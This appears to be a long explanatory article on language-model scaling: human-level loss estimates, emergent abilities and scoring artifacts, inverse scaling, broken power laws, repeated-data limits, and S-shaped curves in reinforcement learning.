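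He called the available human benchmarks spotty, and Shlegeris and colleagues describe a bad one, which put human perplexity at 12 per word. The researchers behind it had asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of weak models, and extended it far beyond the data, without ever measuring people's predictions. For another benchmark, OpenAI had published a human perplexity of 1 to 2 without giving a source.

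We can place the older estimates on GPT-3's curve by converting their units. For the next table, we assume 4.3 characters per token, the average in Kaplan's web text, and use the formula Branwen used for GPT-3, in which the loss is 2.57 × C^(−0.048) nats per token and C is compute in petaflop-days.

| Estimate | Bits per character | Nats per token | Computation at which the curve reaches it (petaflop-days) |
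|---|---|---|---|
| Cover and King, people | 1.25–1.35 | 3.7–4.0 | 0.0001–0.0004 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 3.87 | 0.0002 |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis*, people | 0.7 | 2.09 | 77 |
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 1.79 | 1,900 |
| GPT-3 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 3,640 |

By this conversion, GPT-3 had already passed every human estimate, including Branwen's. The comparison is rough because Shannon's text had no capitals or punctuation, his subjects saw 100 letters while GPT-3 can use thousands, and the formula is unreliable for very small amounts of computation. Even so, the betting estimate, the most direct of the older measurements of people, is in a range that tiny models reach. The fitted curve is smooth across the whole range in the table, including at the human estimates.

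GPT-3 did not gain a person's understanding when its average loss fell below 0.7. Branwen's argument about prediction might suggest that it would, but he imagined a model that predicts as well as a person "for every string". Matching a person's average loss is a much weaker standard, because the few tokens that depend on reasoning barely affect the average.

### Why the curve has no reason to stop at human level

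The training objective does not depend on what people can do. If the irreducible loss reflects only the unpredictability of the text, as Henighan and colleagues assumed, human loss can be well above it.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, which is a reason to doubt the common intuition that a system trained on human writing can at best become as good as the writers. A chemist who reports the yield of a reaction copies the number from an instrument, but a predictor who sees only the preceding text has to estimate it from the chemistry. Similarly, the predictor of a detective story must work out from the clues who the culprit is, which the author knew from the start.

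A web collection also covers many subjects, including case law, recipes and program code. Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that predicting it may take more knowledge than one person can remember. A model that predicted each page as well as a specialist in that page's subject would predict the whole collection better than any one specialist.

A model can get better at prediction without producing better output, because it also learns to imitate its sources' mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can outperform the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules, board positions or player ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500.

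Zhang and colleagues first prove that if every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given situation, a model that reproduces their combined choices exactly will perform at their average, and so can't beat the best of them. Beating the best requires a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its most likely choice. For example, if 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different blunders, a model that imitates them exactly plays the right move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move gets it right every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players.

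At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding serious mistakes at a few critical moments.

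The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Voting helps only when people make different mistakes, because a blunder that most players share also wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation, though three datasets are a small sample. They also state that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

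The chess result therefore answers only part of the intuition about human writers. It concerns how to choose a move from probabilities the model has already learned, and changing the temperature at that stage does not change the training loss. A model can reach a lower loss than a person for a separate reason, which is that knowing many authors and subjects at once improves prediction.

### Words heard and tokens read

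People do learn from far less language than the models. According to Bazin and colleagues, children hear roughly 50 million words by the age of five, when several studies find that they process syntax like adults. Qwen3 8B, one of the models in Scheibner's experiment, was trained on 36 trillion tokens in many languages. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is over 500,000 times as many words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a more typical gap of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times.

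BabyLM is a competition to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters, either 10 million or 100 million. One standard test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and the model must give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, the best entry got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 90% of the time, and their pooled judgements agree 96% of the time.

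The gap is larger than it looks, because most of the models were trained on their text between 3 and 10 times, while a child hears each sentence once. The models also do poorly on constructions that children master despite rarely hearing them. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require "inhuman amounts of data".

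The simplicity of speech to children does not seem to explain the difference. GPT-2-style models scored the same on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia, and other comparisons gave mixed results. The brain may start with built-in expectations about grammar, as the linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued. Children also see what people are talking about and follow their gestures, so a count of words leaves out much of what they learn from. Or the brain may extract more from each sentence. The BabyLM results do not distinguish between these explanations.

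All of them concern the amount of text a learner needs, not a limit on what it can learn. In Hoffmann's formula, training on only 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) adds 2.2 nats to the loss, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla's training text, but the floor is the same. The 2.2 figure is a long extrapolation, since his smallest runs used 5 billion tokens. A learner as efficient as a child would reach a low loss with far less text, but its efficiency would not by itself limit how far a less efficient network could lower its loss with more text.

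## Jumps and plateaus in scores on particular tasks

Language models' average loss fell smoothly past the estimates of human loss, but their scores on particular tasks often don't change smoothly. Some scores stay at the level of guessing while computation grows a hundredfold or more, then climb steeply. Others get worse as models grow. People usually have task scores in mind when they ask whether a model has reached human level, so they can't answer much of that question from a smooth loss curve.

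### Abilities that appear at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden improvement. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In most of their examples, the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model gets no further training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same rise at about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters).

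Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to mathematics, followed a similar pattern in three model families. Models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Some techniques also begin to work only at a certain scale. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

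People can easily mistake a plateau in scores for a limit of a model's design. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla performed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model that reads in one direction like GPT-3, rose above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The plateau was real over the range of sizes tested until then, but GPT-3's developers were wrong about its cause.

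### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss on the tokens of the correct answer is ℓ nats per token. Its probability of getting a token right is then e^(−ℓ). If the answer has L tokens, the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and the errors are independent, then

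score ≈ (e^(−ℓ))^L = e^(−Lℓ)

The table applies this to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss (nats per token) | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right to score, and its errors are independent. Raising its per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.65 removes 1.5 errors per answer but barely changes the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes only one error and raises the score by 24 percentage points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true score of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions and so appears to lack the ability.

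Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also created jumps by changing the scoring in another task. Small networks that classify handwritten characters improve gradually, but seem to acquire the skill suddenly if the score counts only getting several images in a row right.

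They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under just two measures, exact match with the right answer and the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments, because these may simply be the measures that most tests use. Chance may also account for some cases. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump. (Schaeffer and colleagues print a total of about a million, which does not match their own factors.)

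The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps that scoring does not explain

The formula for long answers does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice per question. Each question is still scored all-or-nothing, because the model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. But different questions should reach that point at different scales, so the average over thousands of them should rise gradually. If the average jumps, many questions reached that point at around the same scale, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why.

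A finer measure for such tests is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. With four options, an even guess scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Raising the right option to 0.4 and lowering the others to 0.2 improves the score to 0.48, so the score can improve even when the model's choice stays the same. LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score.

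On other tests, the jump remains even when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They used accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and all three began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain value. They therefore define an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss. The loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly, once the loss passes the threshold. This does not explain why the threshold lies where it does.

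Some jumps may come from the network's depth. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a problem needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps it requires. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. More generous scoring would not let a shallower network solve it. This shows that real jumps are possible, but not that GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was one of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring, measures continuous quantities inside the network instead, and still reports discontinuous changes.

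*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no measure but rises gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on what the measurement is for. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is useless to an accountant, so for that purpose the ability does arrive late and suddenly. The gradual improvement is more informative for someone studying how networks learn. It would also be a better basis for a forecast, but Wei and colleagues could not use the falling loss on their six tasks to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

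### How often scores follow a simple trend

A few well-known jumps could be rare exceptions. To see how common irregular scores are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models. Gadre's team related the error rate on a task to the loss *x* on a fixed collection of text:

error = ε − k · e^(−γx)

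Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants to fit. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops. If a task follows this formula, a few small models are enough to forecast a large model's error.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed this kind of smooth and predictable improvement. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into tasks whose scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend or rose suddenly. The tasks were well-known tests, including some from BIG-Bench.

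The 39% figure depends partly on how the experiments were set up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and at least three of them behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two projects used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in Magnusson's results, which covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over Gadre's wider range. Some irregular scores therefore reflect too little data or a detail of the test. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

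Their comparison of training texts is harder to explain as noise. They took models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, and plotted their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their loss. When they measured the loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores at a higher loss than those trained on C4. When they measured it on program code, the order reversed. Loss is always measured on a particular text, and two models with the same loss on one text can have different losses on another and different scores on the task.

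### Scores that fall as models grow

Getting better at predicting text makes a model worse at some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. The organisers tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude of training computation. Eleven submissions won a third prize, and none met the standard for a higher one. The tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

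In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. A small model may not have memorized the quotation, but a larger one has, and tends to complete it as usual despite the instruction. In another task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and poses a question whose answer depends on the new value. In both, the model has learned what normally comes next in text, which is what training rewards, but the task requires something else.

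McKenzie and colleagues propose three other causes. A model may copy bad reasoning that is common in its training text. It may answer an easier question that resembles the real one, for example by overlooking a "not". Or it may draw the wrong lesson from the solved examples in the prompt. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise from the odds and the stakes. In all the examples the wise bets win, but in the final question either a wise bet loses or an unwise one wins.

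The contest judged the winning tasks by the loss on the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these results. The loss on certain short passages rises with scale while the average loss over all text keeps falling. Henighan and colleagues had found that the loss on nearly every one of their test images fell smoothly with scale. The contest shows that this need not hold for text chosen to mislead a predictor.

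Many of the declines did not continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models trained with up to five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest, and scores still fell steadily on only four of the eleven tasks. On others, the score fell and then rose again. They think a medium-sized model is just capable enough to be misled into solving an easier problem, while a larger one can solve the intended problem. OpenAI reported the same kind of reversal for GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Part of this recovery is to be expected, because entrants looked for tasks on which the models of the time got worse with size, and did not select them for how larger models would do.

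Scores can also improve with scale and then decline, as they did on Prompt Injection, where the model must ignore an instruction hidden in its input. The problem also occurs on tasks that were not written for a contest. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) cites TruthfulQA, an established test on which larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions. It warns that a model design that does well on a benchmark at small scale may do worse as it grows.

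### A formula with breaks

A power law has one slope, so it cannot describe a score that stays flat and then improves, or one that falls and recovers. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Ethan Caballero and colleagues join several power laws together. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error or another measure of performance, x is the scale and a is the limit at infinite scale. The new part is the last factor. When x is far below d, it is almost exactly 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, it is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The break therefore lies at d, c₁ sets the change in slope and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another factor of the same form, with three more constants to fit.

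With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested how well it predicted results at larger scales, which they had held back from the fit. It gave the best predictions of the five formulas they compared on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next best formula was best on 14% and 10%. Most of these fits used a single break. The formula is thus useful for prediction as well as for fitting known results, at least when the data already extend to the latest break.

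Extrapolation fails when a sharp break in the curve lies beyond the fitted data. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition and averaged over more than a thousand runs at each training set size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to about 415 examples.

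The formula shows why more careful measurement would not help much. With c₁ = 1 and a scale one-tenth of the way to the break, a gradual break (f = 1) already lowers the last factor to 0.91, a bend that a careful experiment could detect. With a sharp break (f = 0.1), the factor differs from 1 by about one part in a hundred billion. So a straight line on a log-log plot, however precise, cannot exclude a sharp break further on. The regularity of the loss over many orders of magnitude makes such a break less plausible, but that judgement comes from experience, not from the fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from formulas of this kind as inherently uncertain, and criticises methods that give a single best curve without a range.

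Researchers also use the name "broken power law" for a simpler formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers by fitting their losses with a constant plus two power laws:

L(C) = a + b · C^(−c) + e · C^(−f)

As computation grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. The curve can therefore only become shallower on log-log axes. It can fit a loss with slightly diminishing returns, but it cannot fit a sudden improvement.

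### Forecasting GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had a less familiar companion, a forecast of how well the model would write programs. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. A function either works or it doesn't, so the scoring is all-or-nothing. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

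where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The argument about scoring suggests why the logarithm helps. If a correct answer requires L correct tokens, the pass rate is about e^(−Lℓ), and its negative logarithm is simply L times the loss per token. Should the loss fall as a power of computation, this quantity will too, and the apparent jump becomes a straight line on log-log axes.

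OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a plot only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

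The forecast leaves out the problems most likely to produce surprises. It uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when a small model fails a very hard problem in every attempt. OpenAI could therefore only use problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of tries, which means even the small models already had some weak ability on them. A new ability would show up on problems that no small model can solve, where the formula has no data to extrapolate from. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave Hindsight Neglect as an example, since a forecast from the smaller models would have predicted a decline in performance for GPT-4.

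### Exam scores and human level

Exam scores, unlike the loss, can be compared with the scores of people who took the same exam. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a range of exams and estimated where each would rank among human candidates. The results, from 2023, do not show how today's models perform, but they illustrate how unevenly one family of models can approach human level.

| Exam | GPT-3.5, percentile | GPT-4, percentile |
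|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score on the bar exam rose from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth, while scores on several other exams did not change. The table does not suggest that scores tend to stop at the level of a typical candidate, since the unchanged scores lie at quite different percentiles. One model generation is also too short a span to call any of them a plateau.

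Scores also flatten because tests have a maximum mark. GPT-4 got the top mark in AP Biology, which places it only somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles, because 15% of candidates get that mark. A better model would get the same result. When scores bunch up near a test's maximum, researchers need a harder test to tell whether progress has slowed.

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cannot confirm a law about scale, because undisclosed changes in data or training method could also have contributed. (Training on human feedback apparently mattered little, since GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions without it.) Better methods can outweigh a large difference in scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though the PaLM model also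 used less computation. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Training on human feedback also led people to prefer the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of much larger ones.

The same difficulty affects any chart of the best score on a benchmark over time. Developers change the data, the design and the training method from one model to the next, usually while also increasing the scale. If methods improved fast enough, scores could keep rising after scale had stopped helping. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers have to train a series of models the same way, changing only their size and the amount of text, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did for the loss.

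## Levelling off under reused data and reinforcement learning

Curves do flatten in two kinds of controlled experiment. In one, researchers run out of new text and train on the same text again. In the other, they reward a model for correct answers, and its success rate rises and then levels off. In both cases, the level at which the curve flattens depends heavily on the training method.

### What repeated text is worth

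The formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann assume that every training token is new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs (passes through the training text).

A few epochs cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further repetition helps less and less. To describe this, Muennighoff's team replaced the number of tokens read with a smaller number of effective tokens:

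D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the formula comes from assuming each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. With R* at 15, the fraction is 15/16, and the series 1 + 15/16 + (15/16)² + … adds up to 16. The exponential in the formula closely approximates this sum. However many times a model is trained on a text, it therefore gains no more than it would from one pass over 16 times as much new text.

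| Epochs | Equivalent amount of new text, relative to U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

This makes the loss level off above its irreducible value. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28 for data, 16 times as much text divides the loss due to limited data by about 2.2. Repeating Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens indefinitely would therefore lower that part of the loss from 0.163 to about 0.075 nats, and removing the rest would require more text.

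With too many epochs or parameters, the loss on new text rises again instead of just levelling off, because the network memorises chance details of its training text. This is called overfitting. With 100 million different tokens, the loss was lowest at roughly 20 to 60 times the parameters and epochs of an efficient single pass. The formula has no term for overfitting, so it underestimates the loss of overfitted runs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, to prevent the rise.

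### Lowering the plateau without new text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They were motivated by estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, about 150 million words, and studied how low the loss could go with no limit on computation.

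With the usual settings, more computation soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after Kim's team had chosen the best number of epochs for each. The lowest loss they reached was 3.75 nats per token.

They then increased the weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing the parameters back, while an accident of one passage gives them less support. The customary setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2. With this change the loss fell steadily as the network grew, following

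L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The plateau at 3.43 is close at hand, since the formula puts the model with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 nats of it. The fit has three constants and only four model sizes behind it, though repeating it with different random seeds moved the estimated limit by at most 0.02.

An ensemble lowers the limit further. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same text, each with a different random start and order of passages, and averaged their outputs. Two networks of 300 million parameters did better than one of 600 million, and three did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

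To explain this, Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Often any one of several clues is enough to predict an example. A single network tends to learn one clue and neglect the others, but networks trained separately happen to learn different ones, so their average uses more of the clues in the text. This fits the finding that ensemble members work best with twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, which makes each one worse alone but the ensemble better.

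| Training method, all on the same 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited networks of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

All but the first of these figures are extrapolations, and the last is extrapolated from other extrapolations. But the improvement doesn't depend on them. The team trained an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, and estimated that it matched what the usual settings would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

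Another experiment helps explain the plateau. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a new network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained directly. The new network could therefore represent a much better predictor than ordinary training had found, so neither its size nor the 200 million tokens had limited performance at that point.

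Kim's team repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. With the usual settings, strong weight decay and the largest ensembles, the loss fell at nearly the same rate as text was added, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The fitted loss with unlimited text was also similar, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If this holds, better training makes each token worth several under the usual method, but doesn't change the exponent or the loss with unlimited text. However, the fits are noisy, and 1.6 billion tokens is about a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on.

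### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The problems need checkable answers but not written solutions, so this method offers a way around a shortage of text. In 2023 it was unclear how far it could go. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate in which a sceptic complains that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody has shown it adding new ones.

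Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the results depend on computation. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), mostly on a language model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. The pass rate is the share of these attempts that succeed. They fitted it with

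R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid, the midpoint, is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the efficiency parameter and sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation, and its middle is almost straight. The table compares the curve for a B of 1.7 with a straight line that has the same slope at the midpoint. Khatri and colleagues found a B close to 1.7 in their longest run.

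| Computation, relative to the midpoint | Share of total gain, S-curve | Share of total gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% |
| 4 | 91% | 109% |
| 10 | 98% | 148% |

Between half and twice the midpoint, the curve and the straight line differ by only three percentage points, which noisy measurements could easily hide. Researchers call the straight line log-linear progress, because each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. A success rate can't keep rising this way, because it can't exceed 100%. If a model starts at 40% and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches 100% after four such increases.

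The score cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually, but this does not explain why it should flatten well below that limit. One possible reason is that training compares the answers to each problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. Progress would then be slow while successes are rare, fast when they are mixed with failures, and slow again once most of the problems are ones the model always solves or never solves. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether this explains their ceilings.

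### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues compared training methods by the ceilings and efficiencies of their fitted curves. Three runs of the same method gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two methods' ceilings is weak evidence that one method is better.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formula for updating the model (CISPO in place of DAPO) | Higher at first, about the same in the final method | Faster |
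| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 at first, about the same in the final method | Little change reported |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| Writing new answers while the model updates | About the same | Faster |
| Different scaling of the rewards | About the same | About the same |

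More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. One program generated the answers and another updated the model, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update formula divides one probability by the other, so it is sensitive to the mismatch. Calculating the final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch. Anyone who had seen only the earlier curve might have taken 0.52 for the model's limit.

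Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time. Within ScaleRL, hardly any single choice affected the ceiling, and most of the differences were in speed. With the older update formula, for instance, B was 1.77 instead of 2.01. So whether a choice affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the method. The precision fix mattered little for this model once the other choices were in place, though it still helped a larger one.

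Some methods that learn fastest early on level off at lower performance. Small batches of problems gave better results at first, but larger batches overtook them. Researchers who run a short comparison can therefore favour the wrong method unless they fit the whole curve.

### Predicting a long run

To test their formula, Khatri and colleagues trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours but fitted the curve only to the stretch between 1,500 and 50,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. An ordinary power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same stretch, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When that fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74.

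This is a real forecast, but it covers only a doubling of computation, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics contest improved along with the pass rate, but Khatri and colleagues did not claim to predict performance on new kinds of task.

Far above the midpoint, the S-curve becomes a power law, with the distance to the ceiling shrinking in proportion to C^(−B). The reducible loss in pretraining also follows a power law, but it shrinks far more slowly. When B is 1.7, ten times the computation divides the remaining distance by about 50, whereas in Kaplan's experiments it reduced the loss by only 11%. The exponents aren't directly comparable because they describe different quantities, but the faster decline explains why a single reinforcement learning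 run can reach a visible plateau.

### Amodei's claim that the scaling is the same

In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis meant given that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He gave no measurements, but pointed to other companies' reports that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, and said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks.

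Khatri's S-curve doesn't refute this, because progress in the middle of the curve looks log-linear. The comparison with pretraining also needs care, because Khatri's team held the model and the problem set fixed, whereas the long pretraining curve joins the results of ever larger networks. When the team switched to a larger model, its ceiling was much higher, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the computation. A series of runs in which the model, the problems and the training all grow might keep improving well past the plateau of any one run. Amodei may have had such a series in mind, but outsiders can't check without the data.

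Later experiments show that the two shapes are hard to tell apart. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in separate runs on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some programming. Both a log-linear curve and an S-curve fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When they nearly doubled the computation, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run levelled off in line with the S-curve. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

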